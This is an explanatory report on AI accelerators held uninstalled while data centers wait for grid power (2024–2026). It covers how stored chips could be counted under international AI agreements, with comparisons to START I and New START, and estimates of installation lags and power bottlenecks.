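# AI chips held uninstalled while data centers wait for power, 2024–2026

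## What a stored AI chip is, and why an agreement might count it separately

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Large buyers often receive them by the rack, a cabinet of servers that arrives as one unit. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and cannot run until a crew installs it in a data center and connects it to power and cooling. Between 2024 and 2026, some buyers received hardware they could not yet switch on because grid connections, electrical equipment and buildings were late.

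These buyers had no computing power to spare. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that Microsoft could not build capacity fast enough and was having to choose who got it. Yet in late 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already spoken of chips in inventory that he could not plug in (Redmond Magazine, *Generation AI*, 2025). TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon was taking in billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month while some of its sites had no electricity for them.

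The two facts are compatible because chips and power are supplied separately. A company is short of computing power when it has too few chips running. If the chips arrive before the electricity does, they wait in a warehouse and the shortage continues.

Several research groups have proposed international treaties that would restrict advanced AI by controlling the hardware it runs on. Any such treaty needs a rule for chips that someone owns but has not installed.

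### From the factory to first use

A finished GPU starts out in its maker's stock. It then goes to an assembler, who builds it into a server and installs the server in a rack. The rack is then shipped, and at some point the buyer takes ownership. If the data center is ready, the rack is installed right away; otherwise it goes into storage. Even after a crew has mounted and connected the rack, the hall may not have power yet, and the chip may sit idle after the power comes on because there is no work for it to run.

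A *stored* chip is a finished accelerator that its buyer owns but has not installed in a data center. An *installed* chip is mounted and connected there, working or not. An *idle* chip is an installed one that has power but no work.

| State of the chip | Able to compute now? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| In the maker's stock | No | Neither stored nor installed |
| In transit, or being built into a rack | No | Stored only if the buyer already owns it |
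| Owned and waiting in a warehouse | No | Stored |
| Mounted and connected, without power | No | Installed |
| Powered, without work | Yes | Installed and idle |
| Working | Yes | Installed |

Two of these boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. One is ownership, which depends on contracts. *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026), a German summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes an Amazon procedure called Early Rack Receipt, under which the company takes over racks earlier in the supply chain and pays for them earlier. A rack can therefore join Amazon's stored chips through a change in paperwork, without moving. Anyone counting by ownership would record a jump in the stock and might mistake it for hoarding.

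The other soft boundary is between racks in a warehouse and racks installed in an unpowered data hall. Neither can compute anything. The installed racks are closer to use, since they lack only electricity, and that is a fair reason to classify them differently. But an owner about to exceed a limit on stored chips could then stay under it by installing some racks in an unpowered building that same day.

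### The case for a separate limit

Suppose an agreement allowed each country one million installed chips and ignored all others. A country could keep a second million in storage and still comply. If it later left the agreement, it could double its computing power as fast as it could find electricity for the stored chips. Arms-control specialists call this danger breakout, in which a party gathers the means lawfully and then moves faster than the others can respond.

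Counting every chip toward one total would close that gap, but it would hide how many chips each country is running. Two countries might each have a million chips, with one running 950,000 and the other running 600,000 and storing 400,000. Their totals would be equal, but the second country could add two thirds to its working capacity without buying more chips or breaking the cap.

A sub-limit, meaning a cap on one category inside a wider cap, deals with this case. If no more than 100,000 of the million may be in storage, a country at the full total has at least 900,000 installed, and emptying its warehouses would raise that number by about 11 percent at most. (The number installed is not the number running, for the reason just given about dark halls.)

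The wider cap already limits how many chips a country can ever have, so the sub-limit only restrains how suddenly the number in use can grow. Its drawback is that stock can also build up for innocent reasons, such as the late delivery of an electrical transformer. According to SecurityDog, Amazon's spokesperson told Business Insider that the company regularly keeps finished hardware near its sites and that this is common practice. A workable sub-limit would have to allow for that ordinary stock, however large it turns out to be.

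A second argument for counting stored chips separately is that inspectors would have to look for them differently. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposed AI agreements, conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common unit for comparing chips.) Data centers are recognizable from above by their cooling equipment. A warehouse full of crated racks needs no such equipment and draws hardly any power, so it looks like any other warehouse.

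Sales records can show who bought a chip, but not whether it is running. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a determined search would locate more.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, because covert sites may be hard to detect, many small sites can increasingly train one model together, and AI chips come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors could monitor. The case seems even stronger for stored chips. A chip that inspectors have tracked since the factory stays in their records when it goes into storage, whereas a search for data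 centers would miss it until somebody plugged it in.

### What the missile treaties counted

The model for counting active and inactive hardware separately comes from nuclear arms control. The *New START Treaty*, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires the missile. A third limit covered warheads. The U.S. Department of Defense records that the negotiators agreed on the 800 limit during the talks.

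New START's limit of 800 applied to launchers and bombers, not to missiles in depots, so the gap between 700 and 800 was not an allowance of 100 stored missiles. Soon after the signing, Christopher Ford (2010) examined the treaty's definitions in *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* and concluded that each side could own as many land-based missiles as it liked so long as they stayed out of launchers. He invited readers to prove him wrong, but the treaty's articles support him on this point.

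New START still applied to stored missiles. A new missile came under the treaty when it first left the production facility, whoever held it. After that it could be kept only at listed kinds of site, such as bases, repair shops and storage facilities, and a transfer between sites could last no more than 30 days. Inspectors had the right to check the declared numbers. So the two governments had to account for their spare missiles, but the treaty did not limit how many they could have.

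Ford thought this was a mistake because of mobile missile launchers. Silos are in known places and are hard to reload unobserved, but a truck-mounted launcher can hide, and a crew might reload it in less than four hours. A side with many spare missiles could therefore field a much larger force within hours.

The earlier START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited the number of those missiles. The text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* allows each side 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, of which no more than 125 can be for launchers on railcars. It sets no overall limit on spare silo or submarine missiles.

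| | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Launchers | 110 non-deployed mobile launchers | 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not |
| Missiles outside launchers | 250 for mobile launchers; no overall cap on the rest | No cap |
| Where spare missiles may be | Listed kinds of site, with at most 50 storage and repair facilities | Listed kinds of site |
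| Longest transit | 30 days | 30 days |

Some of the smaller rules in START I are closer to the chip problem than its main numerical limits. Storage facilities had to be at least 100 kilometers from any silo base for the same type of missile, so a missile stored there had to be transported before it could be loaded. A silo base could keep two spare missiles of each type with six sets of loading equipment, or four spares with two sets, so keeping more spares at the base meant having less equipment to load them. If a crew took a land-based missile out of its launcher, left it at the base and put nothing in its place, the missile still counted as being in the launcher, so neither side could lower its deployed count just by lifting missiles out of their silos.

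An AI chip corresponds to the missile, and a powered data center corresponds roughly to the launcher. An agreement on the New START pattern would limit powered data centers and leave stored chips uncapped, on the theory that a chip is harmless without a powered data center to run in. That theory holds while powered data centers are the scarce part, as they were for Microsoft and Amazon, but it gets weaker as more substations come into service. An agreement on the START I pattern would cap the stored chips themselves. The analogy is limited, since the treaties covered hundreds of missiles that both governments hoped never to use, while AI chips number in the millions and their owners want all of them running.

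Neither treaty is still in force. New START expired on February 5, 2026, and the two countries now have no legally binding limits on deploying their strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). This is the first time in more than half a century that they have had none (PBS News, 2026, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*).

### What the proposals for AI would do

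No international agreement caps stored AI chips, and the idea barely appears in proposed agreements. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, two include caps on chip production, and one would gather chips into monitored facilities. Their tables list no limit on stored chips, but the tables merge similar policies into broad categories, so a minor clause could have been left out.

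An earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), did treat storage separately. It sketched a system in which chips could be only in production plants, data centers, storage sites or elimination sites, or in transit for a limited time. Inspectors would check that the storage sites were not secret data centers. Much like New START's rules for spare missiles, the system would restrict where stored chips could be kept but not how many there could be.

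The most detailed text is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with extinction risk from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban the largest training runs and put nearly all AI chips under international monitoring. Its rules apply to any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in the same place count as a group even if they are not networked or switched on. The draft lists Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the predecessor of the GB300 rack, as an example of a group above the threshold, so a single crated rack in a warehouse would be covered.

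The owner's government would have 120 days to bring that rack into a facility declared to the treaty's technical body and to record its location, type, quantity and available serial numbers in a register. The government would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving the rack from the warehouse to a data center would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Surplus and broken chips would count as working chips until inspectors certified their destruction. Smaller groups of chips could stay outside declared sites, but the draft forbids splitting up a large stock to get under the threshold.

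The 120 days look optimistic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering the chips could take longer than finding them, because the declared facilities might first need more data center capacity. Chips were put in warehouses because too little of that capacity was ready. Unless the technical body accepted warehouses as declared facilities, some owners would have no legal place to put their chips.

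The draft's articles on chips set no separate limit on stored ones. The article on production addresses stockpiling by letting the treaty's governing council restrict how many AI chips the world makes each year, partly so that no country builds up a reserve that would shorten its path to superintelligence after withdrawing from the treaty. This limit would slow the growth of the total stock but would not restrict how much of it stays uninstalled. The same article has inspectors track each new chip until it is installed at a declared site, but sets no deadline for installation.

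## How long a chip normally waits between delivery and use

Even a buyer with spare electricity cannot run a new chip on the day it arrives, because a crew first has to move, mount, connect and test the rack. More racks arrive in the meantime, so every large buyer owns some chips that it is not yet using. The number depends on how long each chip waits and how fast the buyer's fleet is growing.

### The steps, and who owns the chip at each one

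Nvidia mostly leaves server building to others. According to Epoch AI, companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most Nvidia servers, and some hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon and Google) assemble their own. A server maker normally buys the GPUs from Nvidia and owns them while it builds and tests the rack. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, Broadcom turns Google's design into a physical chip, orders it from the manufacturer TSMC and sells it to Google, so Google can own a chip before anyone has put it in a server.

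Depending on the contract, the buyer takes ownership when the finished rack leaves the factory or when it reaches the buyer's dock. Amazon's Early Rack Receipt procedure makes this transfer happen earlier. A rack that arrives before its data hall is ready is stored in a staging area or a warehouse near the site.

Storage ends when technicians place the rack in its row and connect it to power, the network and, for a GB300 rack, the pipes that carry cooling liquid. The network can cause delays because a training cluster links thousands of chips, and the first racks installed may have to wait for the last. Engineers then run acceptance tests under heavy load, replace whatever fails, set up the software and give the chips their first work.

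The company whose workloads run on the chips often does not own them. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An inspector looking for stored chips would therefore learn of hardly any from those two developers and would have to ask the cloud companies.

### What the published durations measure

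Epoch AI acknowledges that detailed evidence on the wait is lacking, and the available figures measure different intervals. The most useful figure comes from CoreWeave, a GPU cloud, which is a company that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave disclosed that it took about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But CoreWeave is only one company, and it has a strong reason to hurry because it earns nothing from uninstalled chips.

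Epoch AI uses chip sales to estimate how much hardware is running. It assumes a lag of between 1.5 and 6 months, with a median of about 3 months. The lag begins when a chip company such as Nvidia books the sale. Nvidia's customer may be a server maker, so the lag can include assembly and shipping before the final buyer owns the hardware.

The Futurum Group, a market research firm, reported a longer time after surveying 824 people who make decisions about data center chips. Its *62% of Data Center Semiconductor Buyers Take 4 or More Months* (2026) reports that 61.8 percent needed at least four months to get from purchase to the first production token, the first piece of output a model generates in real use. The largest group, 38.5 percent, took four to six months. Another 16.4 percent took six to nine, 4.4 percent took nine to twelve, and 2.5 percent took a year or more. Only 6.2 percent took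 less than two months. Taking the middle of each bracket gives an average of about five months.

This figure overstates how long chips are stored because it can include time before delivery and after installation. Some respondents may have counted from the day they ordered, and large orders can be slow to arrive. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of GPUs took about half a year. Futurum's research director, Brendan Burke, attributes the delay to software, which engineers have to adapt to the new chips and connect to their existing systems. He concludes that "the binding constraint is engineering effort." Much of that work happens on chips that are already installed. The answers also come from firms of very different sizes, so they describe the typical buyer better than the typical chip.

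Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centers by satellite. Once a building has its roof, Epoch AI allows 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and integrating the network, and it postpones the date of first operation if the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. People sometimes quote this figure when discussing how long chips wait, but it measures the time needed to finish the building. A rack that arrived on the day the roof was finished would wait the full five months, but one that arrived in the last month would wait a few weeks at most, and a sensible buyer schedules deliveries late. Some builders are also much faster than the 150-day default. xAI completed its first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days.

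| Figure | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's installation time | Delivery to CoreWeave | First revenue | About 3 months, later weeks |
| Assumed lag behind chip sales | Chip company books the sale | Chip is available in a data center | 1.5 to 6 months, median about 3 |
| Survey of buyers | Purchase | First production output | 4 months or more for 61.8% |
| Default for new buildings | Roof finished | First operation | 150 days |

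Only CoreWeave's figure counts from when the owner receives the chip. That figure and the assumed sales lag suggest a normal wait of a few weeks to three months, though the evidence is thin.

New hardware can make the wait longer. In early 2025, heating problems reportedly delayed many deployments of Nvidia's GB200 racks by months, after cloud companies had received the servers. Delays in finishing buildings and connecting them to the grid lengthen the wait further.

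Epoch AI argues that delays of this kind cannot persist across the industry without hurting chip sales, because customers will eventually stop buying chips they cannot install. If so, healthy sales growth suggests that recent waits were not severe. This inference seems right over a year or two but is much weaker over a few months, since, as Epoch AI points out, buyers may temporarily over-order to secure future supply.

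### From waiting time to stock

When deliveries are steady, the size of the stock follows from the wait:

stored stock = monthly deliveries × average waiting time

A buyer who receives 10,000 chips a month and holds each one for three months before installing it has the last three months' deliveries on hand, or 30,000 chips. This is an example of Little's law, under which the average stock equals the delivery rate times the average wait, however unevenly the waits are spread. If half the chips went straight into a data center and the other half waited six months, the average wait would still be three months and the stock 30,000. If the average wait rose to four months, the stock would grow to 40,000 without any change in deliveries.

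Using the full waiting time in the formula slightly overstates the stock, because storage ends a little before a chip first runs. The formula also leaves out the spare parts that buyers keep in case chips fail.

Real stocks fluctuate more than the formula implies because buyers often open data centers in large blocks. The first phase of Colossus 2, xAI's second site near Memphis, had 110,000 GPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that it was online by October 2025. If the chips for a block of that size arrived evenly over three months and all started work on the same day, the average chip would wait six weeks, and the average stock over the three months would be 55,000. But the stock would reach 110,000 just before the opening and then fall to zero, so an inspector's count would depend heavily on the date of the visit.

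### How growth enlarges the stored share

A fleet that is growing fast consists largely of recent deliveries, so even a short wait keeps a good part of it in storage. Suppose that the total number of chips ever delivered grows at a constant rate g, and that every chip waits D months. The chips in use today are the ones that had arrived D months ago, when the total was smaller by a factor of e^(−gD). The rest are still waiting:

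stored share = 1 − e^(−gD)

For a fleet that doubles every nine months, g is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 9, or about 0.077 per month. A three-month wait then leaves 21 percent of all chips in storage, a five-month wait 32 percent, and a twelve-month wait 60 percent. The last figure is so high because most of the chips in such a fleet are less than a year old.

Epoch AI's widely quoted nine-month doubling time is for computing power, not the number of chips. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, however, wrote in the *New York Times* in July 2026 that the number of AI chips in the world would double roughly every nine months, from about 20 million, a figure they credited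 to Epoch AI, to about 200 million by the end of 2028.

The number of chips sold grows more slowly than their total computing power, because each generation is faster than the last. Venkat Somala and Josh You report in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent in number between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their computing power doubled. The gap has been wider across the industry. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that chip companies sold about 2.25 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million a year later. The number sold rose by 20 percent, while the computing power of those chips rose by a factor of 2.9. Over that year, the cumulative number of chips sold since 2022 had a doubling time of about 11 months. At the pace of the final quarter, doubling would have taken about 14 months.

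The same estimates allow a check that does not assume smooth growth. If every chip waited exactly three months after its sale, the chips still waiting at the end of September 2025 would be the ones sold in that quarter. Those chips made up 14 percent of the 19.3 million sold since 2022, but 24 percent of the computing power, because they were the newest and fastest.

| Wait for every chip | Formula, nine-month doubling | Share of chips, end of September 2025 | Share of computing power, same date |
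|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| 3 months | 21% | 14% | 24% |
| 5 months | 32% | 22% | 36% |
| 12 months | 60% | 53% | 70% |

The computing-power shares are higher than the formula gives because total computing power was then doubling about every seven months. Growth has since slowed. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, or a doubling in just under nine months. The formula column is therefore roughly right for computing power in late 2026, but too high for the number of chips. An agreement that capped stored chips by computing power would have to allow a larger percentage than one that counted chips.

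None of these shares measures an observed stock of uninstalled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* aims to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not they are online, and some may still belong to a server maker. It also does not subtract retired chips, though Epoch AI expects these to matter little while the fleet is growing so fast.

Faster growth can raise the share of computing power in storage even when the wait stays the same. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If a fleet's total computing power kept growing at that rate, a three-month wait would leave 36 percent of it in storage, compared with 21 percent if it doubled every nine months.

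Epoch AI uses the same reasoning to estimate that 69 percent of the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025 was operational, and 74 percent of Meta's. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 55 to 88 percent for Google and 62 to 91 percent for Meta. Google's share is lower because its fleet grew faster during 2025, by about 3.7 times compared with about 2.8 times for Meta's. These percentages are not evidence of how long chips wait, because Epoch AI calculated them from an assumed lag.

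Chips do not all wait equally long. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of a fleet in which two thirds of the chips spend a year in storage and the rest are installed almost immediately, for an average wait of eight months. If the fleet doubled every nine months and every chip waited exactly eight months, 46 percent would be in storage. With the uneven waits, only 40 percent would be, because the chips that skip storage come from the latest and largest deliveries. Using the average wait in the formula therefore overstates the number of chips in storage when deliveries are growing, but not when they are steady.

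Even with that correction, the ordinary stock can be large. The country in the earlier example has one million chips and a limit of 100,000 in storage. If its fleet doubled every 14 months and each chip waited three months, it would have about 138,000 chips in storage, well over the limit, even if every data center had opened on time with all the power it needed.

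## Why power and buildings fall behind chip deliveries

Many data centers did not open on time. Chips end up in storage when a site opens later than the buyer expected and the hardware is already on its way. Chips usually arrive within a year of the order, while a grid connection in the United States takes about three years, but a buyer who knows that a site will open in 2029 can allow for that difference by ordering the chips in 2028.

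### Lead times

In April 2024, the best-known shortage was still of chips. Aroosh Thillainathan (2024) wrote in *The AI frenzy could fall flat as companies hoard chips*, a commentary for Fortune, that Nvidia's chips took up to 52 weeks to arrive and a new data center took three to five years to develop. He warned that companies were buying hardware without enough data centers to house it. Thillainathan ran Northern Data Group, a data center operator, so he had an interest in saying that such space was scarce. Later figures support what he wrote about how long data centers take to develop.

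Constructing the building is relatively quick, typically taking 12 to 18 months according to Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm that tracks energy and infrastructure projects. But a developer first needs land, permits, equipment and a source of power. The whole process, from buying the land to delivering the data center, can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis.

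Some of the longest waits are for transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. Most published figures come from the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie. Its *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. According to Power Magazine, waits in the firm's survey for the second quarter of 2025 were 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, the transformers that connect power plants to the grid.

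pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts for longer waits, of up to four years for high-capacity units. Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled* (2026) gives up to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020, but that figure comes from Sightline via Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware. Both are upper limits for large transformers, so they are compatible with Wood Mackenzie's averages.

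Demand for transformers has grown faster than factories can supply them. Since 2019, U.S. demand has risen 116 percent for substation transformers and 274 percent for generator step-up transformers. Wood Mackenzie expected imports to provide 80 percent of the country's power transformers in 2025. New factories take years to add supply. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect it to operate until 2028.

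The evidence on switchgear, the breakers and switches that control the current, is weaker. *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, gives backlogs of 45 to 80 weeks. That roughly fits Knuhtsen and colleagues' statement that most critical equipment takes over a year. All this equipment makes up less than a tenth of a data center's cost, but one missing part can delay the entire site.

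A spokesman for the data center developer Digital Realty said that a three-year wait for the grid connection itself is normal in most of the United States (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025, *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power*). Waits are much longer in crowded regions. Morgan Stanley's analysts found waits of five to seven years in some of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Capital alone no longer clears a site*), and Knuhtsen and colleagues give seven to ten years for several metropolitan areas.

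| What the site needs | Usual wait | Longest waits reported | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Under a year | 52 weeks (2024) | Thillainathan |
| Building | 12 to 18 months of construction | Over 4 years, counted from land purchase | Sightline Climate; Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks (2025) | 4 to 5 years | Power Magazine; pv magazine; Slashdot |
| Switchgear | 45 to 80 weeks | – | Introl |
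| Grid connection | About 3 years | 7 to 10 years | Gittelsohn and Ma; Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Gas turbines for on-site power | Several years | – | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

These waits overlap, so the total delay is shorter than their sum. Hyperscalers now order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site. A transformer that takes two and a half years to arrive doesn't delay the project if the developer ordered it three years before it was needed.

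Generating power on site avoids the wait for the grid, but it has its own delays. Oracle and the developer Stack Infrastructure planned to run a large campus in New Mexico entirely on gas turbines. State regulators found that the turbines could emit far more nitrogen oxides than the application allowed for, and in April 2026 Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells. The fuel cells still needed a gas pipeline, which had not been built. The state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle had told investors in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

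### Buildings without power

In November 2025 two new data center buildings stood empty in Santa Clara, California. Digital Realty had applied to build one of them in 2019, and Stack had sought planning approval for the other in 2021. Each was designed for 48 megawatts. The city's utility could not yet supply that much and was spending $450 million on an upgrade due in 2028. Gittelsohn and Ma report that Stack was advertising 12 megawatts for immediate lease and that Digital Realty was trying to get its full supply before the upgrade was complete.

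The two Santa Clara buildings lacked electricity, but there may well be no chips in storage because of them. People sometimes cite them as evidence of stranded chips, yet their developers rent out space, and the tenants usually bring the servers. Neither company would disclose whether it had a tenant, and there is no report of chips waiting for either building.

A buyer can also have thousands of chips in a warehouse because the building meant for them is still under construction. The buyer lacks a warm shell, a building with power and cooling in place and ready for servers. The Santa Clara buildings had walls and floors but were not warm shells.

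Dominion Energy supplies Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In 2024 Dominion said connecting a large data center would take one to three years longer than before, and as long as seven years in some cases. A wait that long hurts developers but probably leaves few chips in storage, because the utility announces it years ahead and nobody orders hardware for a site that far from opening.

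### How much capacity is late

The most quoted count of late projects is from Sightline Climate, which tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024. Developers planned to open at least 16 gigawatts of capacity worldwide in 2026, across about 140 projects. Early in the year, about 5 gigawatts were under construction and the other 11 had only been announced. Sightline predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the year's capacity would open late, compared with 26 percent in 2025.

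The prediction is milder than the underlying count would justify. The 11 gigawatts make up 69 percent of the 16, and with build times of 12 to 18 months, hardly any of that capacity could open by December. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline did not rule out the capacity arriving if builders sped up dramatically.

The outlook for 2027 was similar, with 6.3 of the 21.5 announced gigawatts under construction, according to press reports cited in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). By April, news outlets were running headlines that half of the data centers planned in the United States had been delayed or canceled, though Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations.

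Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline's count is badly wrong. Their satellite images show that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They also argue that Sightline mostly tracks large public announcements, and that many of these are for projects that were never going to open in 2026 because they come from newcomers with no financing, grid study or equipment on order. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of how much hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent over six months.

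Both firms sell their data, and outsiders cannot check SemiAnalysis's model. Still, SemiAnalysis's argument about announcements is convincing, and Sightline's own evidence partly supports it. Olivia Wang, a Sightline analyst, told Latitude Media (2026) that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers. A quarter of the projects planned for 2026 had not disclosed how they would get power.

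The number of chips left in storage depends more on the stage at which projects slip than on the total delayed. A developer without permits or a power contract has probably not ordered any chips, so its delay leaves none in storage. Chips end up in storage when the delay comes a few months before a site is due to open.

Knuhtsen and colleagues describe two such sites. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne was building a data center for Nebius, a GPU cloud company. In March 2025, DataOne planned to have 100 megawatts ready by the end of the year. Suppliers delivered late, and the cooling equipment took much longer to install than the walls had taken to build. By mid-December, about 25 megawatts had power. In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific also missed its target for a site it was preparing for CoreWeave, after problems with permits and weather and a redesign to suit Nvidia's GB200 racks. Tenants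 have to order hardware months ahead, so a delay late in construction can leave them with racks they have nowhere to install.

### Whether power or chips are scarcer

Morgan Stanley has published several forecasts of how much electricity American data centers will lack by 2028, and they differ widely.

| Published in 2026 | Shortfall through 2028 | Workarounds deducted? |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 49 GW, with demand at 74 GW | Apparently not |
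| March | 9 to 18 GW (12 to 25%) | Yes |
| August | 38 GW | No |
| October | 32 GW (34%) | Yes |

The workarounds include on-site turbines, fuel cells and converted Bitcoin mines. The first two forecasts are compatible. Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026) counted the power that developers could not get from existing sources, while the March estimate in Fortune (2026) was a net figure whose percentages fit the same demand of 74 gigawatts.

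The estimated net shortfall had roughly doubled or tripled by October, partly because expected demand had grown to about 94 gigawatts. The October forecast also showed the gap widening to about 72 gigawatts by 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026). The estimate changed too much in seven months to support precise conclusions.

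The bank's 34 percent shortfall is the gap between the power developers would need and the power they could get. It does not mean that a third of all chips will sit in warehouses, because many buyers would respond to a shortage by ordering less. The bank warned that customers might delay deliveries or cancel orders, and EconoTimes adds that cloud companies could have to hold GPUs they had already bought. According to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026), Morgan Stanley expected in November that about 5 gigawatts of American capacity would slip to 2029 while the large cloud companies mostly kept to their spending plans. If those companies also keep to their delivery schedules, some chips will arrive before their sites are ready.

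In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel argues that power is the easier problem. Patel is the chief executive of SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the rebuttal of Sightline. He concedes that only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines. But his firm tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment, and developers can also use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He expects each of these to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade, for a combined total in the hundreds.

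He also sees spare capacity in the grid, which utilities size for the hottest few hours of the year. If batteries and backup plants covered those peaks, about 20 percent of the roughly 1,000-gigawatt grid could serve data centers, though he admits the regulation would be difficult.

Patel argues that electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. By his figures, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and doubling the price of power would raise that to about $1.50. A company that badly needs computing power will pay the extra ten cents, so expensive and inefficient generators are still worth buying. Chips are harder to get at any price, because they depend on a few factories and on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Patel therefore expects chip manufacturing to be a tighter limit than power through 2030.

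The cost argument is strong, but it has little bearing on timing. In New Mexico, Oracle was willing to pay for on-site power and still faced a delay of about two years. Patel himself calls labor a huge constraint and mentions data center delays at Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several GPU clouds. By autumn 2026, the heads of Nvidia and Broadcom were saying that power was harder to arrange than chips or memory, according to 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*, a Chinese article on the Morgan Stanley forecast. Both men run companies that sell chips, so they have a reason to attribute the problem to something else.

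Patel's claim is about national totals over several years. Even if he is right, chips could still end up in storage, because that happens when a single building is late in a particular month.

### Why buyers take chips early

When chips are scarce, buyers have a reason to accept them before they have anywhere to install them, because a buyer who turns down a delivery may lose its place to a competitor. This motive has probably weakened. By autumn 2026 Morgan Stanley's analysts were saying that the industry was producing more chips than it had places to put them, according to *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, 卜's Chinese summary of a column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant.

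Orders are also hard to reverse. A buyer times delivery to match the planned opening of the site. If the opening slips at the last moment, the racks may already be built, and the supplier has little reason to keep them.

The third motive is to fill a site on the day it opens, and some contracts make lateness very expensive. Nscale, a London company, has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing worth $44.6 billion, and Anthropic can end the contract without liability if Nscale delivers late. A supplier in that position would want its racks nearby well before the power comes on.

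By a rough estimate from Patel's prices, getting a chip a month late costs nearly twice as much as getting it a month early. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so if it is useful for five years, a month in storage wastes about $520 of its value. If the chip arrives a month after the hall opens, the owner loses about $1,460 in rent at $2 an hour but avoids a month of depreciation, so the net loss is about $940, ignoring the electricity saved. A buyer who is unsure of the opening date is therefore better off aiming to have the chips slightly early, though interest on the purchase price narrows the difference.

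The same calculations show why buyers avoid storing chips for long. Patel notes that a six-month delay uses up a tenth of a chip's five-year life, and in a shortage the chip is worth most during those months. Bryant likewise writes that hyperscalers buy servers only months before a data center opens, because they do not want to stockpile chips that may become obsolete.

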